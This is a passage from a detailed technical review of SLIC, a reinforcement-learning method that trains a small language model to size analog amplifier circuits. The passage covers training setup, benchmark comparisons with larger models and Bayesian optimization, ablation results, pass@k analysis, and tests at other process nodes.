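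Rewards affect SLIC-Random's path only through the preference for valid edits, so the name Reward-Guided Rollout Steering fits it loosely. SLIC-Random still did best of the three on new tasks with the training topologies, and SLIC-Greedy did clearly worse than the other two.

### Updates, hardware and time

After each batch of rollouts, GRPO updates the model, with two changes to the usual settings. Xu and colleagues raised the limit on how much more likely a token can become before the training objective stops rewarding the change, from 20 to 28 per cent, and kept the limit for making a token less likely at 20 per cent. These uneven limits, taken from DAPO, let the probability of unusual but successful edits rise further in each update, so the model keeps trying different edits for longer. They also turned off the penalty that often keeps a model close to its starting point during reinforcement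 learning.

Each training step uses 16 tasks. With eight turns and eight candidates per turn, that makes up to 16 × 8 × 8 = 1,024 candidate edits. The main run had 400 steps, so it used up to 6,400 tasks and 409,600 candidates. This was slightly less than one pass through the 6,632 tasks in the training set. The number of simulations was lower than the number of candidates, because some rollouts succeeded early and the software rejected some edits without simulating them. Xu and colleagues used a separate set of 420 validation tasks to choose which saved version of the model to keep.

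This is at most about 11,700 candidates for each of the 35 training topologies, close to the about 10,000 simulations that AutoCkt and GCN-RL Circuit Designer used to train on a single circuit. SLIC uses all its simulations to train one model that can also work on other topologies.

The reinforcement learning took about 39 hours on two Nvidia B200 GPUs, with 16 CPU cores per GPU. A step took just under six minutes on average, including writing the candidates, simulating the circuits and updating the model.

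## SLIC against larger models and other methods, November 2026

Xu and colleagues compared SLIC with two much larger language models, a numerical optimizer and other ways of training the same small model. Only GPT-6-Astra beat SLIC overall, and the size of its lead depends on the circuits and the number of turns.

### The benchmark

The researchers adapted the benchmark's 41 amplifier topologies from GANA, a 2020 dataset for software that labels the parts of a circuit, and kept each amplifier together with the circuit that sets its bias currents. They used 35 topologies for training and held out the other six.

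Each task combines a topology with a set of starting sizes and four targets. The in-distribution test has 840 new tasks on the training topologies, 24 for each. The held-out test has 240 tasks, 40 for each of six topologies. In both tests, about 30 per cent of the tasks start from an invalid circuit, such as one that doesn't amplify. Guessing would seldom work, since only 2.3 to 3.4 per cent of the designs the researchers sampled for the held-out topologies met all the targets.

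The benchmark also divides the topologies into simple ones, which have a single input, and complex ones, which amplify the difference between two inputs. These labels describe the circuit's structure, so a simple circuit can still have demanding targets. The training set includes 16 simple and 19 complex topologies, and the held-out set includes two simple and four complex ones.

A language model gets one rollout per task and succeeds if any design in the rollout meets all four targets within the 5 per cent tolerance. Pass@1 is the share of tasks it solves this way, and the researchers report it for the first four turns and for the first eight. Most scores are averages over three runs of the whole test, but GPT-6-Astra's come from a single run.

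### Scores after eight turns

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. Bayesian optimization has no turns, so it had a fixed number of simulations instead.

| Method | In-distribution tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 90.6 | 86.2 |
| SLIC-Random | 87.1 | 70.6 |
| SLIC-Softmax | 84.3 | 72.6 |
| Tree MT-GRPO | 81.2 | 58.3 |
| SLIC-Greedy | 66.5 | 43.9 |
| GRPO on single turns | 61.6 | 47.6 |
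| Bayesian optimization (TuRBO) | 61.6 | 31.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.6 | 26.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 26.5 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B before training | 2.3 | 4.4 |

The scores in the paper's abstract, 87.1 per cent on in-distribution tasks and 72.6 per cent on held-out ones, come from two different models. A company would have to pick one, but the choice matters little on held-out topologies, where the two-point difference between SLIC-Softmax and SLIC-Random could easily be chance.

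The bottom row probably understates what the untrained Qwen3.5-4B can do, because the researchers tested it without the mode that lets it reason at length before answering. They turned that mode off because the model was still reasoning when it reached a limit of 8,000 tokens.

### Against the open-weight model

SLIC-Random solved more than twice as many tasks as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has about 190 times as many parameters. To check that this lead didn't depend on the particular test tasks, Xu and colleagues resampled them at random 10,000 times and recalculated the lead each time. SLIC-Random led by 48.5 points on in-distribution tasks (95 per cent interval 45.6 to 51.5) and by 43.9 points on held-out topologies (38.2 to 49.4).

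DeepSeek was also the teacher model in SLIC's first stage of training. After that stage, the small model scored 26.5 per cent in-distribution, well below DeepSeek. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 87.1 per cent.

Hosted models can change during testing, which may have affected DeepSeek's score. The researchers ran the 840 in-distribution tasks in two batches of 420 at different times, with the same model name, prompts and procedure. DeepSeek solved 35.3 per cent of one batch and 41.9 per cent of the other, while GPT-6-Astra solved 91.0 and 90.2 per cent, so one batch was probably not much harder than the other. Xu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's provider had changed the model or the software running it. Even DeepSeek's higher figure is less than half of SLIC-Random's, so the variation doesn't change their ranking. An engineer who relied on a hosted model could also see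 its results change without warning, which can't happen with a fixed copy on a local machine.

SLIC's lead over DeepSeek is less impressive than the difference in size suggests, because DeepSeek did badly on these tasks. Bayesian optimization, which uses no knowledge of circuits, solved 61.6 per cent of the in-distribution tasks. It also scored higher than DeepSeek on the held-out tasks, though by only five points.

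An earlier version of the experiment compared SLIC with a stronger open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. In that version, SLIC trained an older Qwen model with seven billion parameters on 22-nanometre transistor models, using rollouts of four turns. The tasks had targets for gain, power and phase margin but not bandwidth. The test set had 196 tasks on training topologies and 246 on three held-out topologies. The table gives the percentage solved.

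| Method | In-distribution, 4 turns | In-distribution, 8 turns | Held-out, 4 turns | Held-out, 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.6 | 67.9 | 43.0 | 58.7 |
| SLIC-Random | 60.7 | 65.0 | 50.0 | 52.6 |
| SLIC-Softmax | 58.8 | 64.6 | 59.2 | 66.1 |

This comparison was much closer. Both versions of SLIC were ahead after four turns, but after eight, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had overtaken both on the training topologies and SLIC-Random on the held-out ones. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how SLIC's current model would do against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the result is a reason not to assume the 48-point lead would hold against open-weight models in general.

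### Against GPT-6-Astra

GPT-6-Astra is a much harder model for SLIC to beat. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* that its models had optimized circuits in its own AI chip, Jalapeño, and improved RISC-V processor core designs. That work was on digital hardware, but it suggests that Astra already had some chip design ability when it was tested.

The next table divides the results by type of circuit and number of turns. The SLIC figures marked ≈ are calculated from the other scores.

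| Tasks | Astra, 4 turns | SLIC-Random, 4 turns | SLIC-Softmax, 4 turns | Astra, 8 turns | SLIC-Random, 8 turns | SLIC-Softmax, 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, simple | 77.6 | 86.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 92.7 | 93.9 |
| In-distribution, complex | 58.3 | 64.8 | 59.8 | 86.0 | ≈82 | ≈76 |
| In-distribution, all | 67.1 | 74.9 | 72.5 | 90.6 | 87.1 | 84.3 |
| Held-out, simple | 66.2 | 35.0 | 36.7 | 93.8 | 46.7 | 52.9 |
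| Held-out, complex | 62.5 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Held-out, all | 63.7 | 56.8 | 56.9 | 86.2 | 70.6 | 72.6 |

On the training topologies, SLIC-Random led Astra by 7.8 points after four turns but trailed it by 3.5 after eight. In turns five to eight, Astra solved about 71 per cent of its remaining tasks, while SLIC-Random solved about 49 per cent. Perhaps SLIC has learned a set of repairs that usually work quickly, and Astra is better at finding another approach when the first few edits fail.

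On held-out topologies, Astra led overall after both four and eight turns. After eight turns, it had failed on 14 per cent of the tasks and SLIC-Softmax on 27 per cent. Nearly all of this difference comes from the simple circuits, of which Astra solved 93.8 per cent and SLIC-Softmax 52.9 per cent. On the complex circuits, Astra and both versions of SLIC each solved 82.5 per cent after eight turns, though both versions of SLIC had been slightly ahead after four.

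SLIC-Softmax solved 93.9 per cent of the tasks on the 16 simple topologies it had trained on, so the poor result on held-out simple topologies doesn't show that SLIC can't handle simple amplifiers. That result comes from only two topologies, and the gap could have been much smaller, or larger, with another pair. Xu and colleagues also point out that structurally simple circuits can still need large improvements to meet their targets.

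Xu and colleagues report no significance test for the comparison with Astra. Astra led by 3.5 points on the training topologies after eight turns. A rough calculation that treats the two scores as independent gives a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so this lead is probably real but small. SLIC's lead after four turns and Astra's overall lead on the held-out tasks are both well outside their margins of error. SLIC-Random's 5-point lead on complex held-out circuits after four turns is not, because there were only 160 of those tasks.

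These margins cover only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Running Astra only once adds some more, since it might solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, but these differences should mostly cancel out over this many tasks. SLIC-Random's in-distribution score had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points between runs. The small number of held-out topologies is a bigger problem, and running Astra again on the same six wouldn't help.

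### "As well as or better than"

MIT claimed, in Zewe's words, that SLIC's model works "as well as or better than" a frontier language model. SLIC was much better than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Against GPT-6-Astra, the claim holds on the topologies SLIC trained on if the models have only four turns, and it holds on the complex held-out circuits. It doesn't hold on the held-out tasks overall, or on the training topologies if both models have eight turns.

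The same article later makes the narrower claim that SLIC did better than "complementary baselines and open-weight frontier LLMs". The results support this, though the main test included only one open-weight model. Han's phrase "almost the same results as flagship models" fairly describes 87.1 against 90.6 per cent, but is too generous for 72.6 against 86.2.

The paper presents SLIC's results more carefully than the announcement does. Its conclusion gives SLIC's score and 3.5-point deficit in the same sentence, and adds that SLIC was ahead after four turns. The conclusion omits the larger deficit on held-out topologies, which the results section reports.

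The comparison with Astra matters less to a company that can't send its circuits to a hosted model. Its engineers have to choose among methods that run locally, and SLIC was the best of those in the test.

### Training against prompting

SLIC's training set had an average of about 190 tasks for each training topology, all in the same format as the test and with the same tolerance and eight-turn limit. The hosted models, Astra and DeepSeek, had only their general training and the prompt.

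The in-distribution comparison is therefore between a specialist and two generalists. That is reasonable, since SLIC is meant to test whether a small model can make up for its size by specializing, but it doesn't show that the small model reasons better about circuits. The held-out tasks are a fairer test of that because none of the models had been trained to size those topologies, although SLIC had been trained on the format and the kind of task. Astra's lead was much larger on the held-out tasks.

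The experiment also can't separate the effect of SLIC's training from the effect of the model used. That would require giving a large model the same training. Such a model might do better than both SLIC and Astra, though it would need far more hardware.

The prompt may also have limited the hosted models' performance. Xu and colleagues don't describe a separate prompt for these models, so they probably used the one designed for SLIC, which includes only the latest turn's edits. A short prompt may help a small model, but a large model could compare the results of every edit so far if the prompt included them.

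Hosted models can also do more than propose edits. In *TACS-RF*, Nagulu (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8, a hosted model from Anthropic, as a coding agent that operated professional design software. The agent designed the blocks of a radio transmitter for frequencies of 240 to 251 gigahertz, including an oscillator, amplifiers and an antenna. A human did part of the work, and the results come from simulation. Nagulu did not test the agent on amplifier sizing under a limit of eight simulations, so the two studies can't be ranked against each other. But an agent like this could write a program to calculate transistor sizes, or start a numerical search, before using its first turn. The scores for Astra and DeepSeek therefore measure how well they size amplifiers by prompting alone, and may be well below what the same models could do with tools.

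### How many simulations Bayesian optimization had

Bayesian optimization had 96 simulations per topology for comparison with four turns and 192 for comparison with eight. Xu and colleagues write that this matches SLIC's total simulation budget. This is true for the in-distribution tasks, where each topology has 24 tasks and each task therefore gets four or eight simulations.

The held-out topologies have 40 tasks each, but the optimizer's total number of simulations stayed the same. It therefore had 2.4 or 4.8 simulations per task, 60 per cent of what SLIC was allowed. Having fewer simulations per task could explain part of the optimizer's fall from 61.6 to 31.8 per cent.

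SLIC didn't always use all eight turns either, because a rollout ends when a design succeeds. The main model's successful rollouts took an average of 2.87 turns on training topologies and 3.16 on held-out ones. If every failed rollout used all eight turns, the average across all tasks was about 3.5 turns on training topologies and 4.6 on held-out ones. The held-out average is close to the optimizer's 4.8. SLIC still had an advantage, because it could use up to eight turns on a difficult task while using fewer on easy ones.

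Xu and colleagues don't explain how they divided the optimizer's simulations among the tasks, which affects how to interpret its score of 61.6 per cent. If it searched separately for each task, that score is surprisingly high, because eight simulations are hardly enough to fit a useful statistical model. But the optimizer could have checked each simulated design against the targets of all 24 tasks on a topology. Up to 192 designs would then have been available for each task, and describing the budget as eight per task would be misleading.

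With separate searches, this method would have a very small simulation budget. Yu and colleagues allowed it 300 simulations per attempt in their AutoSizer tests.

SLIC's count excludes training, which involved up to 409,600 candidate designs, or about 380 for each of the 1,080 test tasks. Training is worthwhile if a company has thousands of amplifiers to size, or if simulations are so slow that an engineer has time for only eight per amplifier. For a handful of amplifiers that simulate in milliseconds, an ordinary search with a few hundred trials might be better. The SLIC experiments don't include that comparison.

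### Against the tree method

Tree MT-GRPO is a closer comparison because it started from the same small model and used almost the same number of candidate designs in training. Xu and colleagues gave it four-turn rollouts with three branches per turn, for up to 66 candidates per task, compared with 64 for SLIC-Random. Both models had eight turns in the test.

SLIC-Random did better than the tree method overall, by 5.9 points on in-distribution tasks and 12.3 on held-out ones, although the tree method did slightly better on simple training topologies, with 96.3 per cent against 92.7. Xu and colleagues attribute SLIC-Random's overall lead to the fact that SLIC judges each turn only by its immediate result. They also saw the tree-trained model's choices become much more random during training.

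The shorter rollouts probably don't explain the difference, since a version of SLIC-Random that also trained with four turns scored 89.5 and 69.3 per cent. The treatment of invalid edits might explain some of it. The tree method gave them a reward of −0.1 and compared them with the valid designs, whereas SLIC judges validity separately. In a test on SLIC, judging validity separately added about 6 points on in-distribution tasks, roughly the size of SLIC's lead over the tree method. The result is therefore stronger evidence for SLIC as a whole than for judging each turn by itself instead of looking ahead.

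Ordinary GRPO with one reward per rollout is missing from the main results because its training was unstable. In the earlier experiment with three targets, it trained normally. After eight turns it solved 48.6 per cent of in-distribution tasks and 55.4 per cent of held-out ones, compared with 64.6 per cent and 66.1 per cent for SLIC-Softmax.

### More turns and more attempts

SLIC's model trained with at most eight turns, but Xu and colleagues also let it run for up to 32 turns on half of the in-distribution tasks and all the held-out ones. The best version solved 83.2 per cent of the held-out tasks, compared with 72.6 per cent for SLIC-Softmax after eight turns.

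Extra turns gave diminishing returns. Going from four turns to eight raised SLIC-Softmax's held-out score by almost 16 points, while another 24 turns added only about 11 points to the best SLIC score. At 32 turns, SLIC was still 3 points behind Astra's eight-turn score, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Astra was limited to eight turns, so it has no 32-turn score.

This may be a better comparison for an engineer than one with equal turns, because a local model can easily take more turns when simulations are fast. If each simulation is slow, 32 turns could take days, so the score after four or eight matters more.

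The other way to use more simulations is to start over. The researchers measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k separate rollouts solves a task, with up to 32 rollouts of eight turns each. The model trained only with supervised fine-tuning improved a lot with more attempts, which suggests that it could already produce many of the right edits but rarely did. Still, SLIC-Random solved more tasks in a single rollout than the fine-tuned model did in 32, even though 32 rollouts allowed up to 256 simulations per task.

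This also shows that the fine-tuned model's chance of success varies widely between tasks. If it were 26.5 per cent on every in-distribution task, 32 attempts would solve practically all of them. Since 32 attempts solved fewer tasks than SLIC-Random did in one, there must be a group of tasks that the fine-tuned model almost never gets right. Reinforcement learning therefore made success likely on at least some tasks where it had been very rare.

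### API charges

Xu and colleagues paid about $276 to run GPT-6-Astra once on all 1,080 tasks, or roughly 26 cents per rollout, and about $227 to run DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash three times, or roughly 7 cents per rollout. The difference per solved task is smaller because DeepSeek fails so often. Each solved task cost about 29 cents with Astra and just under 20 cents with DeepSeek.

SLIC has no such charges, but a company has to train and run the model. If a B200 rented for $5 an hour, the 78 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning would cost $390, about as much as 1,500 Astra rollouts. Fine-tuning, collecting the examples for it and any failed training runs would add to this.

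The researchers say they trained a small model partly to avoid paying for repeated calls to hosted models. That saving matters little to an engineer with a few amplifiers to size, because 26 cents is trivial compared with the cost of the engineer's time. It would matter more in the system the researchers hope to build, where several agents would work on different parts of a chip at once and each might need many attempts.

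## Which parts of the training produce the result

To see which parts of SLIC's training mattered, Xu and colleagues trained more versions of the model, each with one component changed, and gave them the same eight-turn tests.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved without and with each component. "Main" means the second score is from the main SLIC-Random model. The other two tests used different settings, so the gains can't be added together.

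| Component | Setting | In-distribution | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity gates in the reward | Main | 82.8 → 87.1 | 63.6 → 70.6 |
| Headroom bonus | With dynamic filtering | 76.4 → 84.9 | 56.7 → ≈68.8 |
| Separate comparison of validity | Rollouts continue after success | 79.0 → 85.2 | 60.4 → 65.3 |
| Stopping at success | Main | 85.2 → 87.1 | 65.3 → 70.6 |
| 5 per cent tolerance in training | Main | 81.7 → 87.1 | 60.1 → 70.6 |
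| Edits without reasoning in the history | Main | 76.8 → 87.1 | 55.7 → 70.6 |
| Eight training turns instead of one | Main | 61.6 → 87.1 | 47.6 → 70.6 |
| Eight training turns instead of four | Main | 89.5 → 87.1 | 69.3 → 70.6 |

The researchers calculated confidence intervals for some of these differences, but the intervals apply only to the particular models they trained. Repeating the training could produce a model that scores a few points higher or lower, so a difference of two or three points is weak evidence.

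### Rewards, validity and tolerance

The headroom bonus added 8.5 points in-distribution (95 per cent interval 6.3 to 10.8) and 12.1 on held-out topologies (7.5 to 16.7). The versions compared, with and without the bonus, both used dynamic filtering, which skips groups of candidates that give the model nothing to learn from. The filter doesn't seem to have helped on these tasks, since the version with both the filter and the bonus scored slightly lower than the main model, which has only the bonus.

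The bonus probably matters more later in training, because the improved model produces more groups in which every design succeeds. A model that aims to exceed its targets can also make small errors and still meet them.

The validity gates, which withhold credit from circuits that don't work as amplifiers, raised the score by 4.3 points in-distribution and by 7.0 on held-out topologies. The held-out gain came almost entirely from complex circuits, where the score rose from 72.3 to 82.5 per cent. On the two simple held-out topologies, where SLIC did worst, the score rose only from 46.2 to 46.7 per cent.

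Comparing validity separately from performance added 6.2 points in-distribution (interval 4.2 to 8.3) and 4.9 on held-out topologies (0.1 to 9.7). Xu and colleagues made about 20 such comparisons, enough that one is likely to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the in-distribution gain was still statistically significant, but the held-out gain was not. Results with a second starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, also support the in-distribution gain. The same change raised its scores from 32.2 to 41.8 per cent in-distribution and from 24.9 to 28.7 per cent on held-out topologies.

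Training without the 5 per cent tolerance lowered the scores by 5.4 and 10.5 points. The test allows the tolerance, but the model trained with it also did better when designs had to meet the targets exactly. The researchers suggest that the looser threshold makes high rewards easier to reach early in training, while the headroom bonus keeps pushing designs past the exact targets.

### Practice over several turns

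Training with single-turn rollouts caused the largest drop in the table. A model trained this way sees only each task's starting circuit, so it never practices working from the results of its own edits, which is most of what the test requires. A one-turn rollout also has only eight candidates, while an eight-turn rollout has up to 64, so the single-turn run learned from fewer candidates unless it had more training steps. This comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

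Four turns per training rollout were enough, though. The model trained this way scored 2.4 points higher than the main model in-distribution and 1.3 points lower on held-out topologies. It also kept improving when the test allowed more turns than in training. Successful rollouts take about three turns on average, so the later turns in training rollouts may add little. A company training its own model could probably use four turns, which would halve the maximum number of simulations per task.

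### What to keep from earlier turns

Putting the model's full previous response in the prompt, instead of only its edits, lowered the scores by 10.3 and 14.9 points. This may be partly because the model's supervised fine-tuning used only the shorter format. The reasoning in the full response might also make the useful information harder to find, or mislead the model when it contains mistakes.

In another test, Xu and colleagues trained SLIC-Softmax on 2,000 tasks, once with only the latest turn's edits and results in the prompt and once with up to eight turns of them. The longer history raised the in-distribution score from 82.8 to 83.6 per cent and the held-out score from 64.9 to 69.2 per cent. These prompts were longer than the ones containing the reasoning, so length alone isn't harmful. Seeing which edits have already failed probably helps on an unfamiliar circuit. The main model doesn't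 have this longer history, so adding it could perhaps improve its held-out score fairly easily.

### Does choosing by reward help?

Reward-Guided Rollout Steering is based on the idea that rewards should help choose which candidate a rollout continues from, but the tests provide little support for this idea.

SLIC-Random ignores the scores of valid candidates, while SLIC-Greedy takes the best-scoring one. SLIC-Random beat SLIC-Greedy by 20.7 points in-distribution (18.1 to 23.3) and by 26.7 points on held-out topologies (21.2 to 32.1). SLIC-Softmax was 2.8 points below SLIC-Random in-distribution and 2.1 points above it on held-out topologies, but only the in-distribution difference was statistically significant.

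Even the preference for valid candidates may not matter much. When the researchers let SLIC-Softmax choose from all eight candidates, it scored 76.9 and 59.6 per cent, compared with 77.5 and 59.3 when it chose only from valid ones. However, invalid candidates have low rewards, so the softmax rule is already less likely to choose them. Removing the restriction might therefore have a larger effect on SLIC-Random.

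Without the restriction, SLIC-Random would build its rollouts almost the same way as TL-GRPO. The model writes all eight candidates from the same prompt, so picking one at random is equivalent to having it write a single response and continuing from that, as TL-GRPO does.

Xu and colleagues compared SLIC's procedure with TL-GRPO's, using dynamic filtering and no headroom bonus. SLIC's procedure scored 76.4 per cent in-distribution, compared with 73.8 for TL-GRPO's. On held-out topologies, it scored 56.7 per cent, compared with 57.6. The researchers accept that this doesn't establish an advantage in generalization. The 2.6-point in-distribution gain is also small enough that a second training run might not reproduce it.

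Steering by reward therefore contributes little to SLIC's strong results. SLIC-Random and TL-GRPO both compare several edits to the same circuit and learn from each turn's result. Li and colleagues had already found that this approach worked better than giving one reward to a whole rollout.

The earlier version of SLIC, with three targets, gives more evidence on this point because it includes a comparison with ordinary GRPO. These are the scores after eight turns:

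| Method | In-distribution | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 12.4 | 7.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 47.6 | 33.9 |
| GRPO with one reward per rollout | 48.6 | 55.4 |
| SLIC-Greedy | 63.4 | 58.7 |
| SLIC-Random | 65.0 | 52.6 |
| SLIC-Softmax | 64.6 | 66.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.9 | 58.7 |

In-distribution, ordinary GRPO barely improved on fine-tuning, while every version of SLIC gained at least 15 points. On the held-out topologies, ordinary GRPO did slightly better than SLIC-Random. These held-out rankings are uncertain because there were only three topologies and SLIC-Random's test runs had a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

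SLIC-Greedy also did about as well as SLIC-Random in this experiment, so always taking the best candidate doesn't always fail. It may have collapsed later because it had eight edits to choose from in training but only one in the test. The earlier version trained with four turns instead of eight, so this mismatch had less time to build up. Letting the greedy model write eight candidates per turn in the test as well, and continuing from the best, could check this explanation.

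In the main experiment, SLIC-Greedy's responses became the longest, and it kept reconsidering its edits with phrases such as "let's revert". SLIC-Softmax more often gave a diagnosis, then the edits, then their expected effects. After a turn that made a circuit worse, SLIC-Softmax recovered about as well on held-out topologies as on familiar ones, while SLIC-Random recovered less well on the held-out ones. A mild preference for good candidates may therefore help with unfamiliar circuits, but the main held-out scores are too close to confirm this.

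### The starting model matters most

Xu and colleagues also applied SLIC to three other Qwen models. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within eight turns.

| Starting model | Held-out, after fine-tuning | In-distribution, after SLIC | Held-out, after SLIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3 | 32.2 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4 | 39.8 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19.9 | 87.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.9 | ≈88.9 | ≈76.1 |

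Changing the base model had a larger effect than any change to SLIC's own components. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-4B both went through the main SLIC-Random training, but Qwen3.5-4B, with half as many parameters, solved 47 percentage points more of the in-distribution tasks and 42 more of the held-out ones. Within the Qwen3.5 family, going from four billion parameters to nine billion raised those scores by only 1.8 and 5.5 points.

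Qwen2.5-7B is harder to compare because it was trained on only about 2,000 tasks, with four candidates per turn and no headroom bonus, although it ran for 800 steps instead of 400. Its scores in the table also come from a run that compared validity and performance together. Comparing them separately brought the model to about the same level as Qwen3-8B, still far below either Qwen3.5 model.

These differences were hard to predict from the scores after fine-tuning. On held-out topologies, Qwen3.5-9B started reinforcement learning three points behind the 4B model and finished ahead of it, while Qwen3-8B started 8.5 points behind and finished 42 behind.

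The paper doesn't explain why the Qwen3.5 models learn so much more. Alibaba may have trained them on more technical text or more multi-turn tasks, or SLIC's settings may suit them better. SLIC improved all four models but made only the Qwen3.5 ones competitive with much larger models, so an engineer who applied the method to another small model couldn't count on similar scores.

This also makes SLIC's published results hard to compare with TL-GRPO's. Li and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen3 generation, which may partly explain its weakness on unfamiliar amplifiers.

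### More reliable, or able to do more?

A model that solves more tasks after reinforcement learning may have gained new abilities, or it may just use its old ones more reliably. Researchers try to tell these apart by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with a large k. If the model could already solve a task before that training but rarely did, at least one of many attempts should succeed.

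To estimate pass@k, researchers usually run n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. The estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For example, if one of four attempts succeeds, three of the six possible pairs include the success, so pass@2 is 50 per cent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

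The untrained models were also already fairly likely to write the answers that the trained models gave. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes good answers more likely without adding new kinds of reasoning, and can narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did widen that range.

In SLIC, new abilities could therefore have come from imitating DeepSeek's edits. But a single rollout from SLIC-Random also beat 32 rollouts from the fine-tuned model. More rollouts can't lower pass@k, so SLIC-Random must be ahead at every number of rollouts up to 32.

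This is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that reinforcement learning only improves reliability. In the mathematics tests, the untrained models sometimes needed more than 32 attempts to catch up. A task with several turns also magnifies small improvements. Suppose a circuit needs four good edits in a row, and the fine-tuned model makes each with a probability of 30 per cent. One rollout then succeeds 0.8 per cent of the time, and 32 rollouts give a 23 per cent chance of at least one success. If reinforcement learning raises the probability of each good edit to 80 per cent, a single rollout succeeds 41 per cent of the time. The trained model is then more likely to succeed in one rollout than the fine-tuned model was in 32, even though it makes no edit that the fine-tuned model couldn't.

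Xu and colleagues similarly interpret their result as showing that the fine-tuned model already had access to successful strategies and that reinforcement learning made it use them more often. A better test would be to give the fine-tuned model several hundred attempts at each task. Any task it never solved, but could solve after reinforcement learning, might reflect a new ability.

Yue and colleagues had suggested that interaction over several turns might take models past the limit they found. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* by training a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81 of 100 such questions, the untrained model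 solved 77, and a model fine-tuned on example searches for the same training questions solved 73. On mathematics without the tool, the reinforcement-trained and untrained models each solved 84 of 100 problems.

The gain over the untrained model is too small to prove much. After reinforcement learning, the model solved five questions it had previously missed and missed one it had previously solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The advantage over fine-tuning is more convincing, since the reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model missed, and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved. Another reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), argues that a suitable training curriculum can also take a model beyond its starting abilities.

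The closest parallel to SLIC is *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026). On four multi-turn tasks, including programming and database queries, trained models continued to outperform untrained ones as the number of attempts grew. But their individual actions were not generally better. In the same situation as the untrained model, the trained model chose the better action 47 per cent of the time in programming and 43 per cent in a navigation game. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, these figures rose to 67 and 66 per cent.

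In another test, the untrained model assigned nearly as much probability to the trained model's individual actions as to its own, but it was much less likely to produce a whole successful sequence of them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine familiar actions more reliably over many turns, which would explain how it can solve new tasks without choosing better individual actions. The two rollouts printed in the SLIC paper are consistent with this explanation, since both recover from an invalid design.

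The models that Zhu and colleagues tested lost much of their advantage when they had only a few turns, whereas SLIC-Random led the fine-tuned model by 61 points in-distribution after both four and eight turns. The reward probably explains the difference. Zhu and colleagues' main training method scored only the end of a rollout, so a model could do well by making mistakes and repairing them later. SLIC scores the circuit after every turn, which rewards edits that work immediately. In the navigation game, where the researchers could calculate the exact value of each move, rewarding individual moves also preserved the advantage when turns were limited.

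## Harder targets, unfamiliar circuits and a commercial process

The main experiments used one set of public transistor models for a generic 65-nanometre process. Xu and colleagues also tested the trained models at five other public technology nodes, with a commercial process design kit, and on a harder set of tasks.

### Five other public nodes

The other nodes were 22, 32, 45, 90 and 130 nanometres. For each one, the researchers switched to its PTM transistor models and moved any out-of-range starting size to within the new limits. They kept the targets from the 65-nanometre tasks and did not train the language model further. The tests used half of the in-distribution tasks and all the held-out ones, with eight turns per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks that SLIC-Softmax solved.

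| Tasks | 65 nm (training node) | Five other nodes |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 83.5 | 73.3 to 79.8 |
| Held-out | 72.6 | 61.9 to 71.0 |

The model lost only about 11 points at the worst node, and it didn't use the hundreds of extra simulations that GCN-RL Circuit Designer and KATO used to move to a new node.

SLIC's percentage edits and the new simulation results at every turn probably make this easier. Xu and colleagues also conclude that some of the strategies the model learned don't depend on the node.

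The test is also easier than the range of nodes suggests, because the permitted sizes hardly change. The maximum length is 100 micrometres at all six nodes, and the minimum varies only from 22 to 85 nanometres. Amplifiers often use transistors much longer than the minimum to get enough gain. In the final folded-cascode design described earlier, the shortest transistor in the amplifier's core is about 143 nanometres long, which every node allows. A model trained at 65 nanometres can therefore use familiar dimensions at the other nodes, and mainly has to adjust to transistors that respond differently.

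A sizing method that uses a language model can also work across nodes without any training. In *A Self-Calibrating Framework for Analog Circuit Sizing Using LLM-Derived Analytical Equations*, Bujana and Karsilayan (2026) had a language model read a netlist and write a Python function that calculates the sizes, with a reason for each one. A single calibration then adjusts the equations to the manufacturing process. The method worked at six nodes from 32 to 180 nanometres, on circuits with 6 to 30 transistors. In comparisons on matched targets, it needed only a few simulations. It needs new equations for each topology, whereas SLIC's model can start on an unfamiliar circuit straight away.

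### TSMC's 65-nanometre process

PTM models are meant for exploring designs rather than finishing them. *Model files*, an IIT Madras web page that offers such models to students, warns against using them to simulate circuits that will be manufactured and recommends the foundry's own models instead. The test with TSMC's commercial kit is therefore closer to what an engineer would need from SLIC.

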